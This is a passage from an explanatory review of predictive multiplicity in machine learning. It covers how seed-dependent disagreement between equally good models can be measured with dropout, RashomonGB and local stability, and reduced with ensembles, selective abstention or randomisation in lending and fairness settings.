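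Ambiguity may still rise after 100 runs. If 1% of runs reverse a particular prediction, 37% of pools of 100 will contain no such run, and a larger pool would probably add that case to the count. Apicella and colleagues say that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets, networks or measures.

### Applying dropout to one trained network

Thousands of runs are practical for a logistic regression but rarely for a large network. In the dropout paper's experiments, training one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, took about 66 minutes. At that speed, 5,000 runs would take 230 days on the same machine.

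The paper proposes altering a single trained network instead:

1. Train one network in the usual way.
2. Make a copy and apply random dropout to it, either by setting some weights to zero or by multiplying each weight by a random number close to 1 (Gaussian dropout).
3. Compute the copy's loss, and keep the copy if it is within the tolerance ε of the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then compare the predictions of the copies that passed.

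Dropout normally operates during training, where later steps can adjust to it. Here nothing adjusts, so the alterations have to be small. The researchers work out how small for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. If the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, deleting a weight w raises the penalised loss by (1 + λ)w². If each weight has a probability r of deletion, and the squares of the weights add up to at most M, the expected rise is at most (1 + λ)rM. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average:

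Pr(copy is within ε) ≥ 1 − (1 + λ)rM / ε

With λ = 0.1, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01, at least 89% of copies qualify. The corresponding bound for neural networks loosens quickly as layers are added, so step 3 is still necessary.

On six tables of financial and medical records, Gaussian dropout produced models 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time to train the original network. It also usually found more conflict than retraining at the same tolerance. The targeted search that Hsu and du Pin Calmon use to estimate Rashomon Capacity found even more conflict, but took over 1,000 times as long per model as dropout.

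The comparison with retraining is less favourable to dropout than it looks. The original networks trained for 100 epochs, but the retrained ones stopped earlier, after one to nine epochs on the bank marketing data. As a result, few of the retrained networks matched the original's loss. On the credit approval data, only 16 of 600 were within a tolerance of 0.004, compared with 72% of the Gaussian dropout copies. A pool of 16 would tend to show less ambiguity than a pool of hundreds, even if both came from the same distribution.

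For larger image networks, the result was reversed, and retraining found more varied models than dropout did. The researchers explain that such networks have many separate good solutions, and dropout explores only the area around one. They suggest retraining a few times and applying dropout to each result. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 models in total, scores varied by at least 0.5 for about 20% of images when dropout was applied to one trained network, and for about 50% when it was applied to five.

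Dropout copies are a sample from a procedure that trains one model and then adds noise, much like output perturbation for privacy, and not from the model distribution of the original training procedure. For example, two facts about an applicant might contribute +3 and −2 to the score in a logistic regression, for a total of 1. Every run that trains for long enough approves this applicant, so μ is zero. Gaussian dropout with a variance of 0.1 gives the score a variance of 0.1 × (9 + 4) = 1.3. About 19% of the copies then refuse the applicant, and μ is 0.62. With a dropout variance of 0.4, μ would be 0.89.

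The filter in step 3 would remove some of these copies, but the frequencies among the rest would still depend on how much noise the analyst chose. The paper's guarantee for estimating how much scores vary assumes that good models are spread evenly in a ball around the trained one, which the researchers acknowledge may be unrealistic. Dropout is therefore a quick way to show that conflicting good models exist, but the disagreement it finds does not measure how much an applicant's result depends on the seed.

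### Recombining the trees of a boosted model

Hsu, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *RashomonGB*, propose a shortcut for gradient boosting, which is widely used on tables of records. Gradient boosting starts from a constant prediction and then adds small decision trees one at a time. Each new tree learns to predict the errors that remain after the earlier ones. RashomonGB changes this as follows:

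1. In each round, train m trees with different seeds on the same remaining errors, and keep only those whose loss is low enough.
2. Compute the remaining errors for the next round, and repeat for T rounds.
3. Build a complete model by choosing any one tree from each round.

With m choices in each of T rounds, there are m^T possible models. For example, two trees in each of three rounds give eight models, while ordinary retraining would make two models from the same six trees.

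In experiments on tabular data, Hsu and colleagues trained ten trees in each of ten rounds, then used two from each round to build 1,024 models with RashomonGB. Using three per round would have given about 59,000, more than they could store. Retraining with the same amount of computation gave ten models. RashomonGB generally found more conflict at a given loss, but much of this advantage may come from its larger pool of models. On the contraception data, only one retrained model met the strictest loss limits, so the measured conflict among retrained models was necessarily zero. When the limit was looser and more retrained models qualified, the two methods' estimates converged.

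Most of the combined models could not have come from an ordinary run. Suppose that, for one applicant, first-round tree A leaves the score 0.2 too low and tree B leaves it 0.2 too high. A second-round tree trained on A's errors adds 0.1, which leaves the score 0.1 too low when combined with A but 0.3 too high when combined with B. In a real run that began with B, the second tree would have learned to subtract about 0.1 instead, leaving the score only 0.1 too high. The combined models therefore differ by 0.4, while the real runs would differ by 0.2.

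The same example shows why combining good trees does not always give a good model. A and B have equal squared errors of 0.04, but after the second round their errors are 0.01 and 0.09. Hsu and colleagues argue that the tolerances for the separate rounds add up to a tolerance for the whole model, but their proof does not cover the case where a later tree works well with one earlier tree but not another. An analyst should therefore check the loss of every combined model directly.

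The combinations probably also vary too little, because they all share one sequence of remaining errors and, with two trees per round, two random combinations have half their trees in common on average. Hsu and colleagues call the method a "local" exploration and retraining a "global" one. They point out that 100 models from separate runs might show more conflict than 1,000 that differ only locally. Because of the overlap, the 1,024 combinations are also far from independent, so the error bound for μ̂ does not apply to them. Like dropout, RashomonGB gives another set of good models, which is useful for finding conflicts or a fairer model but not for estimating how often training returns each prediction.

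### Testing nearby inputs instead of other models

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, generate no other models. They study language models that make predictions from tables. A developer turns each record into text, such as "The income is 40,000", and fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a few labelled examples.

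Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on simple two-dimensional data with several seeds. The models were similarly accurate, but each had scattered patches where it gave the opposite answer to the one it gave for nearby points. The patches appeared in different places for each seed, even in regions where the model should have been confident. A high score for one applicant is therefore weak evidence that a model from another run would give the same answer.

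Their measure, local stability, uses the scores that one model gives to inputs close to the applicant's:

S(x) = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f(x) is the model's score for the class in question, usually the one it predicts. The xᵢ are k random points within a small distance of x in the embedding space, where the model represents text as lists of numbers. The first term is high if the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood, and the second subtracts a penalty for uneven scores.

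Suppose two applicants both score 0.90. If four points near the first score 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90, local stability is 0.89. If four points near the second score 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.35, local stability is about 0.38, which suggests that the second applicant's high score may be an accident of this run.

Hamman and colleagues prove that a prediction with high enough local stability will, with high probability, stay the same across a broad class of equally good fine-tuned models. The proof relies on an assumption about how those models behave. They also tested the measure on models they fine-tuned from two language models, using six datasets that included records on credit, diabetes and heart disease. Local stability predicted conflicts among these models better than the model's confidence did.

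The measure samples inputs rather than models, so it estimates neither p nor μ. It can rank applicants by how likely their predictions are to change, but a value of 0.89 does not mean that 89% of runs agree. It could also miss conflicts between runs that learn different rules, because two models may make opposite predictions for an applicant while each is confident and consistent on similar inputs. The measure should work best for the kind of scattered noise that Hamman and colleagues observed. A lender that can do even 20 or 50 fine-tuning runs could test this by checking whether the runs conflict mainly on applicants in its own data with low local stability.

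## Whether combining runs removes the arbitrariness

A lender that has made many runs to measure disagreement can also combine them, so that no applicant's outcome depends on a single seed. An ensemble does this by averaging the scores of several models or taking a majority vote on their labels.

### An ensemble has its own model distribution

Training 101 models and deploying their majority vote is itself a randomised training procedure that uses 101 seeds per run. A lender that repeats it with new seeds gets a different ensemble, which may reverse some decisions. The disagreement measure μ therefore applies to ensembles as it does to single models.

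Suppose 60% of runs approve an applicant. Among 101 independent runs, the number of approvals has a mean of 60.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. A majority vote rejects the applicant only if 50 or fewer runs approve, which happens about 2% of the time, so combining the runs reduces μ from 0.96 to about 0.08.

The benefit is smaller for applicants on whom the runs are more evenly split:

| Runs that approve | μ, single run | μ, vote of 11 | μ, vote of 101 | μ, vote of 1,001 |
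|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 | below 0.01 |
| 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If each run has exactly a 50% chance of giving a case either label, the majority vote is equally likely to go either way, however many runs it combines. If the chance of one label is 51%, the vote needs about 10,500 runs to be as reliable as a vote of 101 runs at 60%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* therefore treats some inconsistency between ensembles as unavoidable, and recommends checking whether an ensemble of a given size is stable for each case.

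Averaging scores can settle a case that a vote cannot. If half of the runs give an applicant a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.4, the votes split evenly, but the average is 0.65 and a large ensemble would nearly always approve. The two rules can also give opposite answers. If 60% of runs score an applicant at 0.51 and the rest at 0.20, the applicant is approved by vote, but the average is about 0.39, so the applicant is refused under averaging. The outcome then depends on the lender's choice of rule instead of the seed. Such cases may be rare, since Cooper and colleagues tried both rules and saw no major differences.

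In practice, ensembles agree with each other more often than single runs do. Lockfisch and colleagues found this for every medical dataset and network design they tested. On X-rays, however, the ensembles still made some errors consistently, because their members shared them.

### Conflicts after a fairness correction

Combining runs could help most where single runs often disagree. In Long and colleagues' student-performance task, for example, a fairness correction left predictions for 20% of students close to a coin flip, although accuracy and group fairness looked good.

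A similar problem appeared in data from a Brazilian college entrance exam. Corrections reduced the fairness gap between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. With two of the correction methods, the more stable half of the scores became more stable, but the other half varied much more between seeds. With another method, the models agreed on 90% of people, so a fairness correction does not always cause widespread disagreement between models.

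The gap here is the average of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. In the earlier example from Long and colleagues, where each model is a single cutoff, the most accurate cutoff has a gap of 0.15. Limiting the gap to 0.10 rules it out and leaves two others tied for the lowest error, so a random step in training may determine which of the two a run returns.

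Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several corrected models. They prove that two such ensembles, A and B, probably give any one person similar scores:

Pr( |A(x) − B(x)| ≥ ν ) ≤ 4e^(−ν²m/2)

Each ensemble averages m independent runs with equal weights. A more general version of the bound allows unequal weights, provided that no small group of models dominates. The bound holds because each average tends to be close to the average over all possible runs, so the two averages tend to be close to each other.

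For a score difference of 0.1, the bound falls to 5% only with 877 runs. Far fewer runs were enough in the experiments. The most variable scores became as stable as those of the uncorrected forests once each ensemble had 30 models on the exam data and 17 on the student data.

Two similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. To extend the guarantee to labels, Long and colleagues assume that the ensembles are "confident", meaning that a random person's average score has a probability of less than θ of being within δ of 0.5. Two ensembles then give that person different labels with a probability of at most:

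4e^(−2δ²m) + 2θ

If θ is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 5% with 300 runs, and no number of runs can bring it below 4%.

Long and colleagues observe that corrected models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, but an ensemble of these models may still not be confident. If half of the runs score a student near 0 and the other half near 1, the average is about 0.5 even though every model is confident. The assumption that the ensemble is confident therefore probably fails for students whose predictions split almost evenly across runs.

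Combining fair models may also produce an unfair ensemble. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of group A and 20% of group B. If no two models err on the same person in group A, but all three err on the same people in group B, a majority vote corrects every error in group A and none in group B. The ensemble is then wrong only on 20% of group B. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the ensemble's fairness, although the gaps between groups stayed small in their experiments.

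### Abstaining when runs conflict

An ensemble can also abstain from predicting. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained several models with different seeds and counted the votes for the two most common labels. They calculated the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability was at most 5%, the ensemble returned the winning label. Otherwise it abstained.

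Under this rule, the probability that an ensemble contradicts the label most possible runs would give is at most 5% for any case. Five models can never pass the test, even when they all agree, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. With ten models, at least nine must agree.

Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, most of them financial or medical. In German Credit, a small credit-risk dataset, at least one pair of single models conflicted on 57% of the test cases, compared with about 4% to 10% in the other datasets. No two ensembles of ten or more models gave conflicting answers on any test case. This is plausible even for cases that split single models evenly, because an ensemble of ten would answer such a case only about 2% of the time, and two ensembles would give opposite answers about once in 4,300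 pairs.

Abstaining leaves some people without an answer. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of applicants in German Credit, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5%. On the other datasets, ensembles of 20 abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases.

With 20 models, the abstaining ensemble gave a correct answer for 66.4% of all German Credit applicants, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary vote. If the two gave the same label whenever the abstaining ensemble answered, the ordinary vote was right for only about half of the applicants on whom the ensemble abstained, so abstaining gave up little useful information.

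Cooper and colleagues' rule is to abstain when self-consistency, the probability that two runs agree, is below a set minimum. The table compares the two rules for a yes-or-no decision, with that minimum set at 0.75.

| Models | Votes needed, Black and colleagues | Votes needed, Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 854 |

The coin-toss test checks whether the lender has enough runs to identify the more common label. With enough runs, a 51% majority passes. The self-consistency rule requires about 85% of the runs to agree, however many there are. Cooper and colleagues object that Black and colleagues' method does not address the kind of arbitrariness that concerns them, and the bottom row of the table shows why.

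Their stricter rule leads to more abstentions. For random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of people fall below the threshold. On the Old Adult census data, the ensemble abstained more often for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions. The error rate was close to 40% among the people for whom the ensemble abstained and 8% among the rest.

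When an ensemble abstains because its models disagree, somebody still has to decide the case, and a loan officer may be no more consistent than the models. Kulynych and colleagues point out that, with private training, an abstention based on disagreement can reveal information about the training records. Releasing an ensemble also weakens privacy, because by the simplest accounting its members' privacy ε values add up.

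Abstention can depend on the seed too. If 60% of runs approve an applicant, an ensemble of 101 runs using the coin-toss rule approves and abstains about equally often. Of two such ensembles, one would often approve the applicant while the other abstained, though they would almost never give opposite answers.

### Ensembles when the data change

A vote over seeds does not remove the effect of chance in the data, and can increase it. In the earlier example with four equally likely datasets, the shares of runs that approved an applicant were 100%, 90%, 50% and 40%. Two single runs on separately drawn datasets disagree 42% of the time. A vote over a very large number of runs approves the applicant on the first two datasets, is equally likely to approve or refuse on the third, and refuses on the fourth. Two such votes on separately drawn datasets therefore disagree about 47% of the time.

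The models in an ensemble can also train on different data. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested subbagging, which trains each model on a random part of the records, here half. Their main task was to predict causes of death from interviews with relatives in four countries. They trained on 6,115 records and usually combined 500 models. They defined instability as the share of altered datasets on which the prediction for a case changed.

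Subbagging made unstable classifiers much more stable, but made some stable ones less stable. For one decision tree, the average instability after removing a single record rose from 0.002 to 0.013. Under the larger data changes produced by bootstrap sampling, subbagging reduced the same tree's instability from 0.317 to 0.125.

The increase came from the ensemble's own randomness. Each member trains on only half of the records, which is a far larger change than losing one record, and a finite number of members does not average this variation away. When Edelhertz and colleagues repeated subbagging with a naive Bayes classifier on exactly the same data, instability was almost as high as when they removed a record. Naive Bayes normally returns the same model every time it is trained on the same data, so the randomness came from subbagging.

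Instability for the least stable test case barely changed as the ensemble grew, from 0.980 with 500 members to 0.985 with 2,500. Models can be so evenly split on a case that no practical number of them will make the combined prediction stable.

Edelhertz and colleagues could reduce the instability by letting the ensemble return several causes of death when their scores were close. This works well if overlapping sets of causes count as agreement, but much less well on a stricter measure. It is also of little use to a lender, who has to choose between approving and refusing an application.

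The researchers also tried an ensemble that uses about 5,000 of the best decision trees for the full dataset, rather than models trained on partial data. It groups trees with similar predictions and lets the groups vote. Repeating this on unchanged data gives the same result. When the researchers removed some of the data from home-equity credit records, the ensemble reduced average instability from 0.041 to 0.005, as did subbagging. On artificial data designed to have many conflicting good trees, the ensemble reduced instability from 0.275 to 0.080, while subbagging reduced it to 0.033. Even without random steps, the ensemble can change when a record does, because trees near the performance cutoff may enter or leave the set.

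### Whether a stable vote settles the matter

The case for voting is that the result hardly depends on the seed. As the number of runs grows, the vote approaches the label that most possible runs would give, and that label depends only on the data and the procedure. A refused applicant can therefore no longer complain that another seed would probably have changed the result.

A majority vote over many runs may also be more accurate than a single run. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among applicants whom 60% of runs approve, 60% would repay. A single run is right about such an applicant 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while the majority vote is right 60% of the time.

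The objection is that 40% of the runs still reached the opposite conclusion. Voting makes this conflict harder to see without strengthening the evidence about the applicant. An auditor who retrained the whole ensemble would nearly always get the same decision and might conclude that the case was clear. George and colleagues similarly ask whether a procedure for choosing one model from many resolves multiplicity or "merely hide[s] it".

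Cooper and colleagues' "super ensembling" first combines models into votes, then measures how consistently those votes agree. This reduces abstentions, but on Old Adult it raised the error rate among the answered cases from 8% to 14%. If a lender did the same with independent seeds, an applicant approved by 60% of runs would have a self-consistency of 0.52 across single runs and 0.96 across votes. The applicant would therefore pass a threshold of 0.75 only after the voting, although neither the application nor the underlying models had changed.

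Voting therefore does more to address the complaint that a refusal depended on the seed than the complaint that the evidence does not justify it. A lender can address both by keeping the vote count. It could send a refusal by 60 votes to 41 to a person for review and let a refusal by 101 to 0 stand, at least as far as chance in training is concerned.

### Lotteries and shared systems

Kulynych and colleagues reject one possible defence of the randomness, that random training could be fair in the way a lottery is. Drawing lots among equally qualified candidates for a job treats them alike, while choosing the first in alphabetical order does not. But a fair lottery involves a new draw each time it decides between people, whereas training makes its random choices once and produces one fixed model that decides every case. In their view, the model's arbitrary decisions are no better than alphabetical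 order.

If a lender uses a model from a single training run, an applicant it refuses will get the same answer on every identical application, even if 60% of runs would have approved them. A lender could hold a real lottery by keeping many models and drawing one at random for each decision. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for randomness in many decisions like this, where there are too few places or goods for everyone, partly because organisations that all keep choosing the same candidates never learn how other candidates would have done.

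Kulynych and colleagues also discuss a concern raised by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem arises when a whole sector uses the same arbitrary rule, so that a person refused by one lender cannot borrow from another. They do not think that an arbitrary refusal by one lender in itself wrongs the applicant.

Ensembles can make this problem worse. Suppose ten lenders have the same data and training procedure, and only 40% of runs approve a particular applicant:

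| How the lenders decide | Probability that all ten refuse |
|---|---|
| All use the same single run | 60% |
| Each uses its own single run | 0.6% |
| Each uses its own vote of 101 runs | about 82% |

The lenders in the last row share no model, but their votes nearly always agree. Combining runs makes each lender's decision more stable, but it also makes the applicant much more likely to be refused by every lender.

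Creel and Hellman favour drawing a good model at random for each decision. If the ten lenders did this independently, the probability that all of them refused would again be 0.6%. But the lenders would give up the accuracy that voting may add in borderline cases. Kulynych and colleagues add that variety can be harmful in medicine, where conflicting diagnoses may delay treatment for a sick person or lead to treatment for a healthy one.
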